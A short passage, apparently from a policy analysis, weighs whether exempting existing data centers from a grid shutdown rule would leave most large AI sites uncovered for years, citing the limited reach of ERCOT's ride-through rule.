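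Exempting existing sites from a shutdown rule would answer the complaint about retroactivity, but it would leave out the computers already running. ERCOT's ride-through rule doesn't cover most existing data centers or many of those due to open soon. A shutdown rule with the same exemption would take years to cover most large AI sites, unless owners of older ones agreed to add the controls.
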